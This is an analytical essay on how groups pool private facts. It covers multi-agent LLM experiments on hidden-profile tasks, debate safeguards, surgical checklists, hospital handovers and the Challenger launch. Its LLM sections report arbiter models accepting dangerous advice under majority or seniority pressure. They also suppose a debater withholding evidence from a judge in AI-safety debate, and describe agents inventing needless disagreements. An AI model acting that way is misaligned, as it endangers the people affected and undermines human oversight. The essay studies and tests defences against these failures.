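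In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. When the information was divided among the agents, they chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the information.

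### An evacuation with four private facts

In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that West City's hotels have supplies and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school at North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. Each agent has one private fact:

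| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. These facts are complements, like the pump and controller settings. If the group's members share only the two facts about the river, the group may send the villagers towards the fire.

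Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand and adapted five from studies of people. They had GPT-4.1 write 200 more and kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share. This filter makes it hard to blame the groups' failures on difficult reasoning, at least for GPT-4.1.

The agents did not know that their information differed, whereas Stasser and Titus had warned their students about this. In the evacuation task, each agent held eight facts and could not tell which one the others lacked. The instructions also limited each message to one or two sentences, which left room for a fact or two but not for everything an agent knew.

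Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55.0%. Discussion made no difference to GPT-5-Nano, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ended 75 points below its score with full information. So a model that solves these tasks well alone may still do badly in a group.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same problem. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran HiddenBench on two DeepSeek-V4 models, with the agents speaking in turn. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 43.1% of the tasks right, compared with 95.4% when it had all the facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 38.4%, compared with 90.7%.

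For comparison, Li and colleagues recruited 96 people online to do the three handwritten tasks in groups of four. Each group had 15 minutes to chat, and each person earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group was right.

| | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own share of the facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts, before discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

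People did worse than GPT-4.1 when they had all the information, but were better at getting it from one another. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between divided-information and full-information performance for people, and about 31% for GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because it covers only three tasks, and people were paid, which gave them a reason to try that the model may not have had.

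### More rounds, more agents and more dissent

On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds of discussion to 20.0% after 10 and 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that extended discussion reinforces a wrong consensus. They could be right, but the margins of error for the last two figures are about 7 and 3 points, so the drop may be chance. It is clearer that longer discussion alone does not solve the problem.

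Larger groups mostly did worse. GPT-4.1 agents reached 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four, 18.0% in groups of five, 28.3% in groups of six and 2.3% in groups of seven. However, each group size had its own tasks, and there were only five tasks for each size above four. The tasks were also generated so that every agent holds one private fact that the group needs. If each fact had an independent 80% chance of being shared, all of them would be shared in 51% of groups of three but only 21% of groups of seven. Part of the decline therefore comes from larger groups having more facts to find. This would not apply to a hospital that added a fourth specialist to a case where three already held everything relevant, because the group would have no more facts to find.

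Li and colleagues also told some agents to dissent. One dissenter among four GPT-4.1 agents raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but with two, accuracy was only 34.2%. GPT-5-Mini scored 0% without dissent and 36.1% with two or three dissenters. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 88.9% on these tasks without dissent, but a single dissenter cut its accuracy to 30.6%.

A devil's advocate seems to help groups of people on average. These results suggest that anyone adding one to a group of models should test it with the model they are using, since the same instruction can help one group and make another much worse. An agent told to dissent may also object without having any private information, so the others can draw the wrong conclusion from its objection.

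### Forced disclosure and a two-stage discussion

Li and colleagues used 18 tasks to test whether the agents fail because they leave facts out or because they misuse the facts they hear. In one condition, software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised the others' disclosures after each round.

They also tested a two-stage protocol. In the first stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. In the second stage, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

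| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two-stage protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite also improved under the two-stage protocol, from 4.3% to 74.3%.

Forced disclosure almost eliminated the failures, so both models could use the facts once they had them. These models seem to change their answers more readily than the people in the human experiments, at least when the new facts clearly rule out an option.

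The secretary's results complicate this for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A summary contains only what somebody has already said, yet it raised accuracy by 54 points. The agents may therefore have disclosed many of the important facts in discussion and then failed to use them, though the summaries may also have shown them what was still missing. GPT-4.1 gained much less from the secretary, which fits Li and colleagues' view that its main problem was disclosure.

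The two-stage protocol did well even though agents could not share everything. In the evacuation task, each agent could state at most four of its eight facts. If agents picked facts at random, each would state its private fact half the time, and all four private facts would be shared only 6% of the time. The agents must have chosen much better than chance, perhaps because they could see which facts others had already mentioned. But the protocol changes several things at once, so the experiment does not show whether the sharing, the search for objections or the final summary contributed most to the result.

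The scores for ordinary discussion are also strangely low. GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% on the 18 sampled tasks, compared with 32.1% across the 58 four-agent tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3% on the sample, compared with 55.0% on the whole benchmark. A mostly random sample should not lower the scores that much, so something else about the set-up may have differed. GPT-4.1's improvement is large against either baseline, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain from the two-stage protocol may be closer to 18 points than 55.

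Asking agents to disclose information worked less well than forcing them to. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when agents were told that they held different information, and 46.7% when they were told to share all of it. Forced disclosure was practical only because each agent held a few short facts. Software could not usefully paste two hospitals' complete records into an opening message, for the reasons Black and Hunter give for searching selectively.

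### Consilience, a controller for the discussion

Consilience is a program that mediates a discussion. After each message, it decides what should happen next and who should speak. It does not answer the question or supply facts itself. Each turn has four steps.

**Measuring the discussion.** Every agent privately reports a probability for each option. Consilience averages the reports and works out six numbers:

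- uncertainty, which is high when the average is spread over several options
- disagreement, which is high when agents' reports differ from the average
- redundancy, or how much the last message repeated
- evidence gain, or how much new and relevant evidence the last message added
- cost, which is the length of the discussion so far in thousands of words
- premature consensus, which is above zero if the group becomes more than 70% confident early on although the last message added little.

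A language model helps judge redundancy and evidence gain. Consilience then combines the six numbers into one score, J, giving each a fixed weight. Evidence gain lowers J and the other five raise it, so a lower score is better.

A controller picks one of four interventions: challenge the leading option, ask an agent to clarify a disagreement, seek new evidence, or ask an agent that has said little for a useful fact ("route"). Babu and colleagues tried four controllers: a set of fixed rules, a small neural network, a language model, and a language model that could also end the discussion by calling a vote.

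**Checking the intervention.** Consilience tries out every allowed move from the same point in the discussion. For each one, an agent writes a message, all the agents update their probabilities, and the program works out the new J. The regret of the proposed move is

regret = J after the proposed move − lowest J after any allowed move.

If the regret is below a threshold, Consilience accepts the move. Otherwise it uses the move with the lowest regret.

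The program sends a challenge or request for clarification to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average, and a request for evidence to the agent that has spoken least. It uses the same rule when it tries out moves, but adds only the accepted message to the real discussion.

At the end, the agents vote and the option with the most votes wins, with their stated confidence breaking ties.

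None of the six numbers directly measures what the agents have yet to disclose. Disagreement can hint at a private fact that changes its holder's mind, but not at complements, which are facts that matter only in combination. For example, the agent that knows about the dam may report much the same probabilities as the others until someone mentions the level of the river. A cruder rule, asking the agent that has said least, can find the fact about the dam.

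### What the calibration guarantees

Consilience sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to bound a new one. Babu and colleagues first run a set of calibration discussions and record the regret of the controller's proposal at each round. Let n be the number of these discussions that reach round t, and α the error rate they will accept. The threshold εₜ is the k-th smallest recorded regret, where

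k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 discussions and α = 0.1, k is 18, so the threshold is the second-largest regret. If the new discussion is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of their regrets is equally likely, its regret is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being at or below the threshold.

Babu and colleagues prove, for each round separately, that

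Pr(regret of the proposed move ≤ εₜ, given that the discussion reaches round t) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability is over the random draw of both the calibration discussions and the new one, with n held fixed. The controller, prompts and models must be fixed independently of the calibration data. If only eight discussions reach a round and α is 0.1, k is 9, which is more than the eight discussions available. The threshold is then infinite, so the guarantee still holds but doesn't rule anything out.

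Every move Consilience makes has a regret within the threshold, because the program replaces any proposal whose regret exceeds it. This depends on the program keeping the message it tested instead of generating a new one.

The theorem bounds how much worse a move's J is than that of the best alternative for the next message. Babu and colleagues state that it does not guarantee a correct final answer. It also does not bound the chance that a decisive fact stays hidden. Suppose the patient's agent knows about the penicillin allergy, and all four moves would lead to messages that don't mention it. If their J values were 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, no move would have a regret above 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, the program could accept any of them while the allergy stayed private.

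J can also be low when the answer is wrong. If every agent wrongly becomes certain that penicillin is safe, uncertainty and disagreement both fall to zero. The penalty for premature consensus applies only early in the discussion, and only when the last message added little evidence.

The guarantee also applies to each round separately, not to the discussion as a whole. With α = 0.1, each of ten rounds could have a 10% chance of a proposal outside the threshold, so the bounds don't rule out every discussion having at least one. Replacing a move in an early round can also make later rounds differ from the calibration discussions, so Babu and colleagues have to assume exchangeability again for each later round.

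(It is odd to need a threshold at all. To calculate the regret of one proposal, Consilience must already have tried every allowed move, so it knows which one scored best and could simply use it.)

### Accuracy and ablations

On HiddenBench, groups run by a controller with fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in turn. For 11 of the 12 models, the model's best controller matched or beat a single reading of all the facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every task right under the fixed rules.

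Some of this gain may come from the instructions. In Consilience, each agent receives instructions to share useful evidence, along with labels showing which facts everyone can see and which only it can see. HiddenBench doesn't provide those labels. If the discussions without a controller used HiddenBench's own instructions, Consilience had a large advantage apart from its controller, because its agents already knew which facts the others lacked. Real participants often don't know this. A fair test would give the same labels to agents that speak in turn.

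Babu and colleagues also report results without the conformal check. The averages for the 12 models that appear in both sets of results are:

| Controller | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 82% | 83% |
| Language model | 80% | 80% |
| Language model that can call a vote | 80% | 80% |
| Neural network | 76% | 77% |

So the part of Consilience that carries the guarantee seems to add almost nothing to accuracy.

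Similarly, another test suggests that a move can fall within the threshold and still be a poor choice. With Qwen3-8B, Babu and colleagues had the program choose at random among the moves within the threshold. The fixed-rule version then succeeded in 64.5% of trials, compared with 91.1% when the program used the controller's proposal as usual. The version that could call a vote succeeded in 63.0%, compared with 86.7%. The paper's main text describes the differences between controllers in this test as small, but the other two versions reached 82.75%.

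When one kind of move was removed at a time, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points without "route", 3.8 without requests for new evidence, and 1.2 without challenges. It did not fall without requests to clarify disagreements. The first two losses were much larger, at 13.8 and 12.3 points, for the controller that could call a vote, probably because it ended some discussions before the agents had shared their facts. These results suggest that getting every agent to contribute matters more than exploring disagreements, as one would expect when many of the private facts are complements.

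The method of choosing the speaker made little difference. Consilience's rule improved J slightly more than taking turns did, but taking turns had slightly lower regret. A chair who can't measure everyone's probabilities may therefore lose little by having people take turns, provided that she asks each person for something new.

Babu and colleagues ran a second benchmark on group travel plans, in which each traveller has private likes and dislikes. A plan gains two points for meeting a strong wish and one for a mild wish, and loses points for including things travellers want to avoid. The right plan is the one with the highest total score. Single agents with all the information chose the right plan 37% of the time across the 12 models. Agents that took turns in discussion reached 50%, and the controller that could call a vote reached 67%.

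Disclosure is not enough on these tasks, because a model given every preference still usually gets the answer wrong. The same could happen with a safety decision that depends on ten moderate risks. The pooled decision is the one a competent reasoner would make with all the facts, and a language model with all the facts is not always that competent. A group can therefore beat that model and still fall well short of the pooled decision.

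### Typed moves and their cost

ProCLAIM gives participants templates for particular arguments. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, tested a looser structure with four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. Each agent was assigned to frame the problem, explore options, challenge them or integrate the group's ideas. Every message had to use one or more of 14 typed acts, such as "propose", "challenge", "ground" (tie a point to evidence) or "update" (revise one's own view).

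The agents first wrote down their views separately, then challenged and revised the options, and finally scored those that remained. In about half the sessions, they didn't converge within two rounds, so a fixed procedure picked the winner. The only formal guarantee Prakash proves is that the process always ends.

A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated the answers to 45 tasks from 1 to 10.

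| Tasks | Structured group | Free debate | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profile | 9.56 | 9.03 | 9.25 |
| New evidence arriving late | 9.24 | 8.45 | 9.60 |
| Risk analysis | 8.48 | 7.83 | 8.85 |
| Software architecture | 8.13 | 5.78 | 8.73 |
| Routine decisions | 5.39 | 8.58 | 7.88 |
| All 45 tasks | 8.24 | 7.75 | 8.84 |

On the 40 tasks that were not routine, structured groups scored 0.95 points higher than groups in free debate. On the routine tasks, structure did serious harm because the agents invented disagreements about simple questions and made the answers needlessly complicated. Over all the tasks, a single agent scored significantly higher than the structured group. It used about 3,800 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per task, while the group used about 238,000.

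The structured group beat the single agent only on the hidden-profile tasks, but there were just five of these and the margin was 0.31 points. Prakash does not say that the agents received different facts. The single agent had the full problem and scored 9.25, so the tasks may have tested whether agents could combine perspectives on a problem they had all read. The result is useful evidence about integration, but it may not show that typed acts bring out private facts.

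Prakash could not show which parts of the structure mattered. Versions without the roles, the typed acts or the decision procedure all scored slightly higher than the full system, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The structured group left a better record. It produced a minority report in 98% of its sessions and always stated what would justify reopening the decision, while none of the other methods did either. An objection that lost the vote could therefore still reach a safety officer who knows why it matters. But the structured group listed an average of only 4.3 risks per task, compared with 10.5 for the single agent, so a good record doesn't prove that a group has searched widely for risks.

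### Pressure to accept unsafe advice

In hidden profiles, the main problem is that facts stay private. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the safe evidence is available but other agents argue against it. Each of their 100 cases has a question and documents, some with safe guidance and some with dangerous advice. In one case, a database administrator must decide whether to fall back on an old encryption standard with a known vulnerability.

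In Mao and colleagues' experiment, five agents read different documents and argue over three phases, then an arbiter, another copy of the model, makes the final decision. The researchers ran every case under seven conditions, keeping the question and documents the same but varying how many agents argued for the dangerous advice, how senior those agents seemed and how confident they sounded. The table shows how often the arbiter accepted the dangerous advice when all the agents used the model deepseek-chat.

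| Condition | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A minority argues for the unsafe advice | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| A majority argues for the unsafe advice | 68% | 100% | 2% |
| An agent on the unsafe side has a senior title | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| An agent on the safe side has a senior title | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The unsafe side sounds certain and the safe side hedges | 33% | 100% | 0% |
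| Both sides sound equally confident | 0% | 6% | 0% |

A single model that read the documents without debate never accepted the dangerous advice. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also went from accepting it 0% of the time to 100% when a majority argued for it. Qwen-Plus accepted it at most 87% of the time, in the condition with a senior title.

According to Mao and colleagues, the arbiter sees both the documents and the discussion. It therefore had the safe guidance but still followed the other agents, which makes this a failure of integration. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found a similar effect in people, who used the same facts less well once they knew their colleagues' preferences.

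But much of the pressure came from the researchers' instructions. They assigned agents to argue for the dangerous advice and, in the conditions with a senior title, told the others to defer to that title. The 86% therefore measures deference in a group told to defer, and is weaker evidence of whether models defer without being told to. The worry is still realistic, since a company could easily give one agent the title of lead reviewer and tell the rest to respect its judgement.

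Telling the arbiter to ignore social pressure did not work. When a majority argued for the dangerous advice, the software could not read 81% of the arbiter's answers.

### A safeguard that already has the evidence

The safeguard in the table has three steps. First, the arbiter reads the question and all the documents and writes down a provisional decision before seeing any of the discussion. Software then removes names, titles and expressions of certainty from the discussion. Finally, the arbiter reads what is left and may change its decision only if somebody points to evidence that justifies the change.

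The safeguard kept acceptance of the dangerous advice to 2% or less in all four models. In a separate run that tested the safeguard's parts, acceptance was 5% with the complete version. With 100 cases, the difference from 2% could be due to chance. Acceptance rose to 16% without the provisional decision, and fell to zero with a stricter version that enforces the provisional decision unless the evidence overturns it.

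This safeguard protects well against a persuasive majority, but it doesn't bring out private information. The arbiter starts with all the evidence, so the debaters don't have to disclose anything to it. A single model with the same documents rejected the dangerous advice every time, so in these cases the safeguard mainly undoes damage the debate caused.

When information is divided among the agents, the arbiter's first reading would cover only part of the evidence, and the last step could do harm. Suppose the documents say that a donor's infection is harmless if the patient gets penicillin, and the arbiter provisionally approves the transplant on that condition. The agent for the patient's hospital then mentions that the patient is allergic to penicillin. If the documents don't mention the allergy, a strict arbiter might treat this as an unsupported attempt to overturn its decision. It would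 be safer for the arbiter to suspend the decision whenever someone raises a specific new danger, until somebody checks it, while still requiring evidence before accepting a risk.

The other two steps could transfer more easily. Each participant could write down a provisional view of its own evidence before the discussion, and software could hide who is senior. Writing views down first would preserve a record of worries that participants might not raise later under pressure, but neither step would help a participant recognize that an apparently harmless fact matters to someone else.

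### When only the debaters have read the evidence

A debate can also have a judge who has not read the evidence. Prakash cites *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems. In one version, two agents read a long document and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only their arguments. If one debater leaves out a passage that hurts its case, the other has a reason to quote it. Software can check that each quotation appears in the document, which makes it verifiable evidence.

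This debate setup deals with the part of the problem that Mao and colleagues' safeguard avoids, since the judge has to get the facts from people or programs with reasons to be selective. But it gives both debaters the same document, while in a joint safety decision often only one side has read the relevant page. Suppose a page shows that a transplant would be dangerous, and one of two debaters is given it at random. Half the time, the debater arguing for the transplant will have the page and gain by not mentioning it, and the other debater cannot quote a page it has never seen.

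If both debaters have the same source, the judge's accuracy would therefore not show how well debate elicits a fact that only one side has. To test that, researchers could divide the document between the debaters and compare the judge's answers with those of a reader who has all of it. They could also vary which side holds the damaging page and whether the judge knows that the page exists. A judge who knows can treat silence about the page as a warning, as in the case of the engineer with a crane certificate.

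## Hospital trials and accident investigations

Hospital studies measure how teams communicate and what happens to patients. Researchers cannot simply count how often a group finds the right answer, because outside the laboratory nobody knows beforehand which private fact will matter.

### Briefings before surgery

*Evaluation of a preoperative checklist and team briefing* (Lingard et al., 2008) reports a 13-month study of team briefings at a Canadian teaching hospital. Surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists held a short discussion guided by a checklist before 302 operations. Observers counted communication failures, such as information that came too late or never reached the person who needed it, before and after the hospital introduced the briefings.

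The average fell from 3.95 failures per operation to 1.31. About a third of the briefings had what OR Manager's *Briefings head off communication failures* (2008) calls "functional utility", meaning that they, for example, exposed a problem or filled a gap in someone's knowledge. That share gives some idea of how often private facts matter in practice, which hidden-profile experiments can't show. But a briefing could count as useful without changing how the surgeon operated, and some of the facts would probably have come out later anyway.

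The study had no separate comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the improvement. *Impact of preoperative briefings on operating room delays* (2008) reports a smaller effect on a more practical measure. Unexpected delays fell by 31%, and communication breakdowns that led to delays fell by 19%.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) measured harm to patients at eight hospitals around the world that introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The surgical team goes through the checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

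*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before and three months after the whole province adopted such checklists. The study covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
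| Urbach and colleagues | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that the most likely reason was that many teams had not really used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands. The eight hospitals in the WHO study had local teams to introduce the checklist and researchers watching.

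However, if a checklist works only where people are keen on it, the Ontario result is a better guide to what happens when a government requires one. The WHO study also compared each hospital only with its own past, and a near-halving of deaths is a large effect to expect from a few minutes of talk.

The Ontario study does not rule out a smaller benefit, though. Its margin of error for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. Suppose that asking everyone for their concerns saves one patient in 5,000. The death rate would fall from 0.71% to 0.69%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in this study, but the question would have saved about 21 of the 106,000 patients in the later period.

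A Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) had a stronger design, because surgical departments at two hospitals started using the checklist one after another in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though this drop could have been due to chance. So there is reasonable evidence that a checklist prevents complications when a hospital introduces it carefully.

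It is much less clear that the checklist works by bringing out private facts. Some items are reminders, such as to check whether the patient has had antibiotics within the last hour. Others are questions that only one person may be able to answer, such as whether the surgeon expects any unusual steps. In the WHO study, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. That change could have prevented many infections without anyone learning anything new about a patient.

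### Handing patients over

I-PASS is a programme for handovers at the end of a shift, when a doctor who knows the patients passes responsibility for them to another. The departing doctor states how ill each patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and says what might go wrong. The arriving doctor then repeats the main points back, so both can notice anything that hasn't been taken in.

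In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff programme. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, with significant falls at six of the nine hospitals. Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which is some evidence that the later patients were not simply less ill, although the study had no comparison hospitals without the programme.

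In a 2023 follow-up by the same team, harm that clinicians linked to handovers fell by 47% across 32 hospitals. The clinicians reported these events themselves, so enthusiasm for the programme could have affected the figure.

I-PASS is closer to a test of disclosure than the surgical checklist, because its whole purpose is to pass on what one doctor knows. But the hospitals also gave their doctors workshops, practice and feedback and ran a publicity campaign, which may have made the doctors more careful about everything. None of these studies isolated the effect of drawing out private facts, which would require giving every team the same training and reminders but asking only some teams what each member knows.

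### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past two rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Morton Thiokol in Utah made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

The evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy launch site in Florida held a teleconference about the cold forecast. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs it from their testimony.

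Thiokol's engineers reported that the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, had launched with its O-rings at 53°F, and that more hot gas had got past the main O-ring than on any other flight. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to fill the gap it is meant to seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

Somebody objected that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the parts, answered that the cold flight had left much more soot, and that it was jet black. The others asked him to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how the O-ring rubber returns to its shape. George Hardy of Marshall said that Thiokol's recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against it.

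Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line but took thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers. When Thiokol rejoined the call, its booster manager, Joseph Kilminster, recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz of Marshall asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

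Disclosure went fairly well in the meeting up to the break. The people with the worrying facts recognised that they mattered, found out who needed them and stated them within hours of hearing the forecast. Any mistakes in handling those facts came later, when the group had to use them.

During the break, people at Marshall and Kennedy could not hear the discussion in Utah, so most of the NASA staff learned that Thiokol had changed its mind but not that its engineers still objected. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, said he would have opposed the launch if he had known that nearly all the engineers did. Reinartz's final question could have brought out their objections, but Boisjoly believed that he had already made his case and that the decision belonged to management. Those who knew of the objections didn't want to overrule their own managers in front of a customer, or saw no point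 in trying.

One Thiokol manager, Allan McDonald, did keep arguing. He was at Kennedy, where he told Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that he would cancel the launch if the decision were his. They told him it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

### What did not reach the people in charge of the launch

The authority to launch lay higher up, with Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters and Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Neither they nor Gene Thomas, the launch director, were on the teleconference.

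| Fact | Who had it | What reached Moore, Aldrich or Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall had formally restricted launches because of O-ring damage, then waived the restriction six times in a row | Marshall's booster project | Nothing |
| Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F | Everyone on the teleconference | Nothing |
| Thiokol's engineers still objected | The people in the Utah room, and partly Mulloy and Reinartz | Nothing |
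| The lower part of the right booster appeared to be at about 8°F | The team inspecting the launch pad for ice | Nothing |
| Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice | Rockwell's managers | A warning that Aldrich did not take as an objection |

At about 11:30 that night, shortly after the teleconference, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich. Mulloy told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings.

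Mulloy's explanation makes this easier to understand. NASA's written launch criteria covered the weather in the recovery area, and required managers to discuss it if it was outside the limits, but did not cover the temperature of the joints. Mulloy regarded the O-rings as a matter for his own level that Thiokol and Marshall had settled. The ice team also did not report its booster temperatures, because no criterion mentioned them. Having a list of required topics led people to raise the risk to the parachutes, but also let them feel that they had no duty to report the risk to the crew.

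NASA had also asked open questions. That afternoon, managers polled the participants for any constraints on the launch and later asked them to call if a problem arose. Thiokol's engineers raised a problem within hours, but Reinartz decided not to report it to more senior managers.

The formal records did not help either. The Rogers Commission found that five days before the launch, somebody marked the O-ring problem as closed in the system Marshall used to track faults. Mulloy said this was a mistake. Thiokol had asked to close the item while it was still looking for a solution, and staff entered the closure before he ruled on the request. The readiness review relied on that system to flag open problems, so nobody had to explain this one. A mediator program that searched the same records would have missed it.

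Rockwell's warning failed in another way. Its managers in California had concluded that launching was unsafe, because ice shaken off the tower might hit the orbiter. At the launch meeting, its representatives said that they could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich heard a small extra risk from a company that did not insist on stopping. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous too. A rule requiring each contractor to answer "go" or "no-go" would probably have exposed the disagreement. (The ice did not cause the accident.)

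Besides habit, commercial and schedule pressures gave people reasons to keep quiet. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, and the House Committee on Science and Technology, in its own inquiry, pointed to pressure from NASA's goal of 24 flights a year. Lund didn't dispute the reversal but described it differently. He said Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to show the opposite: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." ProCLAIM likewise places the burden of proof on whoever objects.

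### The flights left out of the comparison

The participants could also have judged the effect of temperature from all the earlier flights, but their discussion drew on the seven with O-ring damage. Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley that explains this mistake. If you plot the damage on those seven flights against temperature, the points form a rough U, with the most damage at 53°F and some at 75°F, so there appears to be no trend.

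The flights without damage were missing, because people thought that they held no information about the effect of temperature. According to the Rogers Commission, the full record was as follows:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that all four of the coldest would be damaged is

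(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 0.003,

or about one in 300. The dividing line came after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it would have looked to someone who had to choose a line in advance. The Commission also counted by air temperature, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damage, as did every launch below that. The same calculation then gives about one in 58.

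Dalal and colleagues fitted a curve to 23 of the earlier flights, which avoided having to choose a line. They estimated that at 31°F, the forecast temperature, the chance of a catastrophic failure of the joint was at least 13%. Waiting until 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. No earlier flight had been near 31°F, so the 13% depends heavily on the curve continuing as they assumed. But a competent reasoner could have preferred a warmer day without an exact figure.

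This was mainly, but not purely, a failure of integration. Thiokol and NASA together had the record of every flight, and the undamaged flights were not secret. Lighthall (1991), in *Launching the Space Shuttle Challenger*, reached a similar view from the testimony and data, concluding that the participants' analysis and reasoning were flawed and drawing lessons for training engineers. However, the facts were scattered, and *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, raises doubts about whether anybody had collated them by that night. Nobody on the call asked to see the flights without damage, though asking would have taken little effort.

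### Vaughan's explanation

The Commission blamed poor communication and managers who kept problems to themselves. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Over several years, engineers and managers had found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, studied it, and accepted it as a tolerable risk. Each safe return made it easier to accept the risk again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

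On her account, the teleconference failed partly because of what the participants counted as evidence. People in NASA's engineering culture expected numbers, so they gave little weight to Boisjoly's description of the soot, although he was right about it. They heard the fact but had no accepted way to use it.

The testimony supports both explanations, at different points. Vaughan's explanation fits the teleconference better, because participants voiced their doubts about temperature and the group discounted them. The Commission's fits the hours afterwards, when nobody told Aldrich or Moore that there had been an argument. It also fits some of the earlier months, when Robert Ebeling of Thiokol thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

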